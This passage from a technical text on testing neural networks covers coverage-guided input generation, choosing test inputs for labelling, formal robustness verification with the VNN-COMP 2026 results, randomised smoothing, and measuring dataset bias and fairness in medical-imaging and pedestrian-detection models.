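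A coverage-guided program starts with a few real inputs, alters one, and keeps the altered version for further alteration if it raises coverage. DeepTest combines two alterations at a time, favoring those that have already raised coverage for the same image. Tian and colleagues compared this search with applying every alteration at ten strengths. Their 100 original images covered 46% of the neurons in the part of Chauffeur that processes single images. The 7,000 images made without guidance covered 75%, and 254 images from the guided search covered 88%.

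*RobOT* (2021) describes two later tools that use the finer criteria. DeepHunter alters randomly chosen starting inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and ADAPT adjusts its strategy for choosing neurons as it runs.

### Whether coverage finds faults

Coverage-guided testing assumes that a test set that activates more of the network is more likely to expose its errors. The sceptics mentioned earlier doubt this assumption.

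Defenders of neuron coverage can show that it responds to the content of an image. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, while images of two different digits had 46. Tian and colleagues reported that coverage varies with the steering angle, with a strong rank correlation of 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. The two weak correlations are statistically significant because the sample was large, but that doesn't make them useful. Even a strong correlation with steering angle doesn't show that coverage is related to steering errors.

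Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore's search on digit images with and without the coverage term. In each of three trials, including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because a program can produce endless slight variations of one failure, and that the coverage term made the images more diverse. The first point is right, but they measured diversity by how far the images had moved from their starting points, and a bigger change to an image doesn't necessarily expose a different fault.

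More recent evidence is mixed. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing test inputs from a large collection. For steering networks, inputs chosen to maximise neuron coverage produced 66 wrong predictions on average, compared with 38 for random selections of the same size. For classifiers, coverage did worse than random selection, averaging 8.6 wrong predictions against 15.6. On ordinary film reviews, coverage found 2.4 errors and random selection found 20.4.

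*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and lists the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. It also calls for standard ways to evaluate these methods, since studies differ in their data, models and measures of success. On this evidence, coverage may help a program generate varied inputs, but a high coverage figure should not count as evidence that a model is safe.

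### Choosing which inputs to label

A developer who has collected 10,000 unlabelled images may be able to pay experts to label only 200. Test selection is the choice of those 200. A simple method, DeepGini, picks the inputs about which the classifier is least certain. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it assigns to the classes, the Gini score is

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58, while probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 give about 0.10. The developer scores every image and sends the 200 with the highest scores to the experts.

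The method gives low scores to confident mistakes. An image misread with 97.6% confidence, the average in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, scores at most 0.05 and would rank near the bottom of the list. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses the network's internal activity instead. It measures how far the activity for a new input is from the activity for training examples of the predicted class, relative to the distance between that class and the others.

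The 2026 comparison covered 15 selection methods, including random choice, and 13 models that classified handwritten digits, film reviews or Android apps, or steered a car. The researchers tested the models on ordinary data and on mixtures in which half the inputs came from a different distribution, because they were corrupted, altered by an attack, more recent, taken from another collection, or drawn with different proportions of each class. With budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, this made 1,640 combinations. The table gives averages for the 22 classification settings, with an average budget of 125 labels.

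| Selection method | Wrong predictions found | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Geometric diversity (varied image or text features) | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 13.8 |

The methods that find the most errors give the worst estimates of accuracy because they select so many failures. If 84% of the chosen inputs are failures, the model appears to be right only 16% of the time. More surprisingly, random selection also estimated accuracy better than the four methods designed for that purpose. A developer who can label 200 inputs might therefore choose 100 at random to estimate accuracy and 100 with DSA to find failures, keeping the two results separate. If accuracy is near 90%, the random sample gives an estimate with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

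A count of wrong predictions can also exaggerate how many faults a method has found, since many of the errors may have the same cause. The researchers grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained models on part of a cluster. Accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and by 16 to 32 points on other clusters, so the clusters are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for separate faults. On ordinary film reviews, DSA found about 120 errors in roughly two clusters. DAT, which combines DeepGini with random choice, found only 33 errors, but they fell into seven clusters, so a developer would learn more from them.

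DSA and DeepGini cannot be used for steering, because a network that outputs an angle has no class probabilities. Neuron coverage did best on that task. No method was best at both finding errors and choosing data for retraining. DSA was the best at finding classification errors, but retraining classifiers on the data it selected slightly reduced their accuracy.

The rankings changed little from one kind of distribution shift to another, which is useful because developers seldom know in advance which kind will occur. But the largest network had only 19 million weights, and three of the four tasks were classification, so it is unclear whether the rankings hold for large models that analyze scans or generate text.

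### Telling a valid input from a meaningless one

A failure on a generated input matters only if the input could occur and the answer the test assumes is still correct. Some of DeepTest's settings make this doubtful. It enlarged images by a factor of up to six and shifted them by up to 100 pixels, after which the road may no longer be visible.

The easiest check is a set of rules about what the sensor or file format can produce. Pei and colleagues kept pixel values between 0 and 255 and allowed only three kinds of change to images: uniform brightening or darkening, one rectangle covering part of the view, and small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, their search could add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components but not remove them, so the app would not lose a permission it needed. These rules guarantee that an input is possible, but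 not that its label is still correct. For example, a black rectangle that covers a pedestrian produces a possible image but changes the correct output.

People have to judge whether the original label is still correct for the altered images, but they need to check only a sample. They should label the altered images without seeing the originals or the network's predictions, since either could influence them. If their labels match the expected ones for all 100 images in a random sample, at most about 3% of the whole set is invalid, at 95% confidence. The tester should draw a separate sample from the reported failures, because a search for failures tends to select invalid images.

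Realism is harder to judge. Tian and colleagues concede that DeepTest's rain and fog may not match real weather, which varies with the position of the sun and the size of the drops. DeepRoad creates weather with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, the results look better than DeepTest's, but the generator has to be trained first. A generator can also alter the scene, such as by erasing a distant car, so a person still needs to check its images.

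The most convincing way to test artificial rain images is to compare the network's error rate on them with its error rate on a small set of recordings in real rain. If the rates are similar, the artificial images are a reasonable substitute. An automatic filter that rejects everything unlike the training data is a poor alternative. If the training data contain no snow, the filter will reject not only unrealistic images but also the realistic snow scenes that the developer needs as tests.

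## Proving that no small perturbation changes the output

A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the altered inputs an attacker could choose. If an attacker can raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph by one brightness level, or leave it unchanged, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. A mathematical proof covers all of them at once, so it can establish a lower limit on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot do.

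Let s(x′) be the score of the correct class for an input x′, minus the highest score of any other class. To verify a network at an image x, a program called a verifier has to show that

s(x′) > 0 for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample (an x′ for which s is zero or negative), or it may run out of time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. An unsound verifier can therefore certify a network that fails, while an incomplete one may leave some cases undecided.

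### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₂ − h₁

Here y plays the part of s, so the decision is correct while y is positive. With both inputs at 0.5, y is 0.5. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Interval propagation calculates a lowest and highest value for each quantity in turn:

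1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₂.
4. The output y is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

This proves that y stays positive, for little more work than running the network twice.

With a radius of 0.15, the same steps give h₂ ≥ 0.2 and h₁ ≤ 0.3, so the lower bound on y is −0.1 and the proof fails. The true minimum of y is 0.2. The bound is too low because h₂ is 0.2 only when both inputs are 0.35, and h₁ can reach 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.65. No input satisfies both conditions, but interval propagation treats the neurons as if they had separate inputs. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer, and the intervals soon become too wide to prove anything.

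### Linear relaxation

A tighter method carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. At radius 0.15 the sum inside h₂ is always positive, so h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 exactly. The difference inside h₁ can have either sign, which makes h₁ an undecided neuron. Its graph is flat from −0.3 to 0 and then rises to 0.3. A straight line that joins the two ends never falls below the graph, so

h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15.

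Replacing the bent graph with straight lines is called linear relaxation. Putting the line into the formula for y gives

y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.65,

which is lowest when both inputs are 0.35. The result is 0.05, so y is positive after all. The table compares the methods at three radii.

| Radius | Interval bound on y | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
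| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Some bounds also need a line below the ReLU graph, and many slopes are possible. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves its bounds by gradient ascent, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from the undecided neuron, and a verifier can remove it by treating the two signs of x₁ − x₂ as separate cases. At radius 0.15:

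- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.2.

The same split gives 0.1 at radius 0.20, where linear relaxation failed. The split works only because the verifier keeps the formulas. With intervals alone, the second case would still allow h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.2.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure on a large scale. The verifier calculates a bound and, if it is not positive, splits on one undecided neuron and calculates a bound for each half. It drops every part it has proved and splits the others again, until no parts remain or it finds a counterexample.

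Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 of them allow about a million and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds remove most cases early, but the number of undecided neurons still matters more than the size of the network. For example, Relusplitter, a set of competition problems, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which made the same properties harder to prove. A larger ε has a similar effect because it widens the range of each neuron's input.

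If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can divide the input ranges instead. This is often better for controllers that read a handful of sensor values, but not for networks that take images as input.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu system advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The inputs are five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, and each of the five outputs stands for one piece of advice.

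Researchers first tried to verify such networks with general-purpose logic solvers, which had to consider both cases of every ReLU. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver with built-in rules for ReLU, which could postpone splitting a neuron into its two cases until necessary. It handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and its developers used it to check safety properties of the ACAS Xu prototype. These properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, while a robustness proof for an image classifier usually covers small changes to a single photograph.

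The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same networks and properties became a standard test of 186 problems. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all entries on rented computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a set of problems chooses the time limit for each problem. Entries earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems.

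Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its developers won for the fourth year running in 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024), and they won again in 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck came second with 92%, followed by PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. The best tools combine linear relaxation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. A deliberately simple entry, which used an attack and linear relaxation without splitting, produced only 544 proofs, although part of the difference may come from its slower hardware.

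Almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91% of the other problems. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Weights | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
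| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table and has the best record, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are hard to verify although they are small. A transformer, the design behind current language models, multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input, and these operations add to the error from approximating ReLUs. The benchmark's designers also cut the number of layers and used a budget of just 1/255. They left out the images that linear relaxation could verify easily, as they did for the photographs with 100 classes, so these shares understate what a verifier would achieve on typical images.

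The traffic-sign result matters most for the road camera. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, even for the smallest perturbation size. These networks use weights of +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and the best of them labels 96% of German signs correctly.

### What provable robustness costs

Developers can make proofs easier by training the network to keep its bounds tight, which is called certified training. One of the 2026 problem sets includes some of the best such networks for the CIFAR-10 photographs. One of them labels 57.19% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it keeps the correct label on 35.49% of images under any perturbation within a budget of 8/255. The RobustBench leader labels 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under known attacks, but the second figure does not prove that other attacks would fail.

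The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of images, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, and slow verification doesn't explain the gap. Training for provability made the network less accurate and probably less robust than the leader. Time matters more at 2/255. For one wide network, α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 60.28% of images and timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 14.33%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

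For an engineer, this means that a proof is affordable mainly for small networks, small budgets or few inputs. (The same bounds can sometimes guarantee that a repair works.)

### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. The 2026 organisers counted 955 wrong or missing counterexamples and false claims from the newcomer Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These counts include both false proofs, which are dangerous, and faulty counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time. A bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples caused many of Agate's errors. Vibecheck had no such errors in the main track, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

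A false proof is hard to detect when nobody can find a counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No other entrant found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems for which an attack could find one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that another tool, Marabou, also reported 100% on the transformer benchmark in 2023, a result that later turned out to be unsound. ACT's result may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation.

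To test verifiers directly, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to make mistakes at chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere nearby. This gave them 206 hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reported a proof for one of those problems was wrong. They found bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. An engineer can run the same test on a verifier before relying on it, and can check the most important properties with two unrelated verifiers. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually output its proof so that a simpler program can check it.

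### Proofs by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's neurons. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f that copes well with random noise into a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + η) = c].

Here η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every number in the image. In practice, the program makes many noisy copies of the image, runs f on each and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p, g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

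R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between two classes is a flat surface at distance R. Noise then leaves the image on its own side with probability Φ(R/σ), and solving p = Φ(R/σ) for R gives the formula.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This allows a single number in the image to change by 163 of the 255 brightness levels. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a change spread evenly over all of them can alter each by only 0.64/√150,528 = 0.00165, or 0.42 of a level. Changing every number by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, gives an ℓ₂ distance of 6.1, almost ten times the radius.

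Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least about 0.88 with 95% confidence, and the radius falls to just under 0.6. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, and has a small chance of being wrong.

The method works on networks too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ₂ length below 0.5. But the guarantee applies to g, so the product must also classify noisy copies in operation. With 100 copies per frame, processing 30 frames a second would take 3,000 network runs a second. A larger σ could increase the radius but also hides more of the image. The basic method certifies only ℓ₂ distances, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*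 (2022) describes variants for other shapes.

### Rotation, shear, weather and text

Letting each pixel change independently is a poor model of a moving camera. In the MetaRoom problems, a camera in an indoor scene turns or moves slightly, and the network has to recognise the same object. The designers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and required verifiers to cover all combinations of values within those ranges. Some combinations are images that no camera position could produce, so a counterexample may be one of these, but a proof still covers the real movement. α,β-CROWN produced 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples for 100 problems. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, whereas a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre between two frames.

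Another approach is to place an image generator in front of the classifier and verify the two as one network. In one problem set, the generator slants handwritten digits to varying degrees (a shear), and six tools solved all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. In another, the generator draws a vehicle ahead of the car from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true value. Some of these combined networks contain transformers, and the largest has 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN still solved 20 of the 21 problems, probably because a verifier can divide the ranges of five inputs fairly easily.

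Developers could state a property about fog in the same way, with fog density as one of the generator's inputs. The proof would then hold for every image the generator can produce, so its value would depend on how closely those images resemble real fog.

The sentence classifiers in the competition work on 30 numbers that a language model calculates from each sentence. The designers reworded a sentence in many ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting points and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the rest. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, and a patient could phrase a question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that calculates the numbers, so a clinical-notes developer could use this method to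 check a small filter but not the program that writes the notes.

### What a proof leaves out

A robustness proof holds only for the stated set of changes, so a proof for small pixel changes does not cover stickers or fog. For image classifiers, each proof also covers only one image. If a verifier succeeds on 66% of test images, that percentage is still a test score, and dataset bias can make it misleading.

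The proof relies on the label for the correct answer. If a radiologist missed a collapsed lung and labelled the X-ray "routine", a proof may show that the tool will repeat the error under every small change to the image. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a correct label can also become wrong when the perturbation budget is large.

Rounding errors can make a deployed network behave differently from the one in the proof. Verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 instead of 1, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and that order can differ between processors. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on a particular system, which every verifier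 they tested failed to detect.

An attacker could exploit that trick only by supplying the network, so it mainly concerns developers who use models built by others. Ordinary rounding matters when s is close to zero. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another. When they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong results rose from 62 to 495, mostly from a tool that searches for failures and can't prove their absence. A developer can require s to exceed a small positive margin and rerun counterexamples on the product's own hardware. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, would allow a proof about the deployed network itself.

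The rest of the system also lies outside the proof. If a network correctly recognises a school bus under every small perturbation, the planning software can still drive past it. A safety case has to connect the proven property to a hazard. Some verification problems include more of the system. In one set of 80, which combine a drone's controller with a model of its flight, the task is to determine whether the controller keeps the drone stable. Two tools solved all 80. But the flight model is another small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of motion, and the proofs don't cover the difference between that approximation and a real drone.

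## Finding and correcting dataset bias

If 95% of the pedestrians in a camera's test images belong to one group, and the camera detects 98.5% of them but only 78.5% of the rest, its overall detection rate is 97.5% (0.95 × 98.5 + 0.05 × 78.5). This average doesn't show that the camera misses people in the smaller group about 14 times as often.

To find the lower figure, a developer has to label cases from that group. Estimating a rate p to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, takes

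n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

cases. For a rate of 78.5% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is about 720. In a random sample only one case in 20 comes from the group, so the developer would have to label some 14,400. Looking for members of the group directly is much cheaper, but the developer then has to know which group to look for. It helps to know how bias gets into data.

### Four sources of bias

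A dataset may contain too few examples of a group or condition. In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on medical image collections with an imbalance between men and women are biased. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites their work as evidence that adding X-rays from a group improves a model's performance on that group.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Many US health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict who would cost the most. Black patients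 cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

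Accidental cues predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two sites together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of its apparent skill thus came from telling the two hospitals apart. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images, and ranking patients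 by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference in the pneumonia rate between the two hospitals improved results on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC measured on it is uncertain by about 0.07 either way. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar failure, in which models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

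Finally, the people who supplied the labels may have been prejudiced. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, cite evidence that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in White ones. X-ray datasets take their labels from clinical records, so a model can learn these errors. This source of bias is the hardest to confirm because the test labels come from the same records, and a model that repeats a doctor's mistake is marked correct. The researchers did not compare the labels with independent diagnoses, so prejudice remains a plausible but unproven explanation of their results. To check the labels, a developer could ask radiologists to reread a sample of images without telling them who the patients are.

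*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) warns that different sources of bias may need different corrections. Adding more X-rays of Black patients would not help if their labels had the same errors as the existing ones.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three public X-ray collections from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They studied the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. The X-ray tool from the earlier examples would send an ill patient who received this label to the back of the queue. They trained each network five times, applied the same cut-off to all patients, and compared how often each group received a false "no finding".

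On the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rates were often even higher for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. On the Stanford and combined data, the models also missed disease most often in women and younger patients. On the NIH data, they instead missed it most often in men and patients over 80. This difference may be partly due to chance, since the researchers had only 37 test images for estimating the rate in the oldest group. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illnesses it studies.

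Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that the models were systematically classifying these patients as healthy, because random errors would have raised both rates. A shared cut-off could produce the same pattern in any group where disease is rarer, since the model learns to give its members lower disease scores. This explanation fits the youngest patients, who were ill far less often. Sick patients face the same delay whatever the cause. Moving the cut-off might fix this one, but it would not fix bad labels.

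Other studies have measured these gaps. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that rates of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, Glocker and colleagues found that performance in detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. Larger models that combine images and text still have the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 points in false "no finding" labels between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

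### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four test sets. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, and a third settled disagreements. One test set already had skin-tone labels. The researchers included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden by other objects, and counted a person as missed if the detector's box did not overlap enough with the labelled box.

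The table shows the average miss rates of the eight detectors. The labels cover different sets of images, so the figures can be compared only within each pair.

| Groups compared | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 20.3% / 21.5% | 17.2% / 17.3% | 33.2% / 36.6% |
| Adults / children | 23.8% / 43.9% | 18.8% / 41.3% | 37.7% / 63.2% |
| Light skin / dark skin | 30.2% / 29.7% | 27.3% / 27.2% | 47.2% / 44.0% |

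The miss rate for children was 20.14 percentage points higher, which the paper describes as 20.14% higher. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. The night-time figure for children is less certain because the main night-time set contained only 68 children.

A more accurate detector does not necessarily have a smaller gap in miss rates between groups. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Averaging over detectors can also hide gaps in individual ones. The overall gap for skin tone is only 0.4 percentage points, but three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Most of the specialised detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often.

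Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because detectors struggle with small objects. They found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to occupy small areas of the image. The gap remained when they repeated the comparison with fewer adults in the test set. That rules out one artefact of the test, but the study does not show whether the training data contained too few children. An engineer could compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap disappears, a sharper camera may help more than extra pictures of children.

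These miss rates apply to single images, so the developer still has to compare the groups over whole encounters.

### Measures of fairness and why they conflict

Fairness has several mathematical definitions. Equal error rates require the model to make a given kind of error equally often in every group. For missed disease, that means

Pr[h(x) = ill | c(x) = ill, group a]

is the same for every group a, where h(x) is the model's answer and c(x) the true one. Li and colleagues measured the difference between groups in the corresponding rate for pedestrians.

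Calibration concerns what a risk score means. If r(x) is the score, a calibrated model satisfies

Pr[c(x) = ill | r(x) = r, group a] = r

for every score and every group. Of the patients with a score of 0.3, 30% should turn out to be ill, whether they are men or women.

Equal treatment of similar individuals compares pairs of people instead of groups. It requires

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ k · d(x, x′),

where d measures how much two cases differ in ways that matter for the decision, and k is a constant. The difficulty is choosing d, because someone has to decide which differences matter.

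These definitions generally can't all hold at once. Suppose 500 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger patients are ill. A tool finds 90% of the sick patients in both groups and raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy ones, so its error rates are equal. Among the older patients it raises 450 correct and 50 false alarms, and an alarm is right 90% of the time. Among the younger patients it raises 90 of each, so an alarm is right only half the time. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

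p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of the group that is ill, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If t and f are the same for two groups but p differs, this share differs too, unless the tool never raises a false alarm. A developer could raise the cut-off for younger patients to make their alarms more reliable, but the tool would then miss more of their disease. It would also treat two patients with equal scores differently because of their age.

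The X-ray studies show the same conflict. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the models missed more disease in women and young patients, but a "no finding" result was more reliable for these groups because fewer of the young patients were ill. Yang and colleagues compared many models for the "no finding" label and found that those with more equal error rates across age groups tended to have a larger calibration gap (correlation of −0.85).

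A model can also satisfy a definition of fairness that is applied to the wrong label. The health-care algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, which was what the hospital cared about. Among patients with a middling risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995.

For a safety hazard, the engineer should choose the measure based on the error that causes the harm. In the running examples, the dangerous error is missing a pedestrian or a collapsed lung, so the engineer should measure the miss rate in each group. Setting a maximum miss rate for every group is better than requiring equal rates, because the rates can be equal and still too high. Calibration also matters if a doctor reads the score as a probability. Equal treatment of similar individuals is less useful as a safety requirement, but it is easy to turn into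 a test.

### Testing for unequal treatment

The simplest fairness test alters only a personal attribute in the input and checks whether the output changes, which makes it a kind of metamorphic test. For the clinical-notes tool, a tester could replace "he" with "she" throughout a transcript and compare the drugs, doses and symptoms in the notes generated from the two versions. The tester should also run each original transcript twice, because language models often give different answers to the same input. If the drug list changes in 12 of 1,000 altered transcripts and in 10 of 1,000 repeated ones, the test provides no clear evidence of bias.

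A tester can also search for pairs of cases that the model treats differently. For a model that reads a table of patient data, the search might go as follows:

1. Generate realistic records and change one attribute, such as sex, in each.
2. Keep the pairs for which the decision changes.
3. Make small changes to the other fields in those pairs, such as age or blood pressure, and look for more pairs nearby.
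4. Discard impossible records, such as a pregnant man created by changing the sex field.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to change the attribute in a random sample of real records. As with the searches in simulation, the number of pairs found is not a failure rate.

A model can pass these tests and still be unfair. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed because it did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would have had no effect. Leaving an attribute out of an image model's inputs achieves even less. Yang and colleagues showed that the internal activity of networks trained only to recognise disease revealed a patient's age, sex and race. It is also hard to change only the patient's sex in an X-ray, because anatomy differs between the sexes and an image generator might alter signs of disease at the same time.

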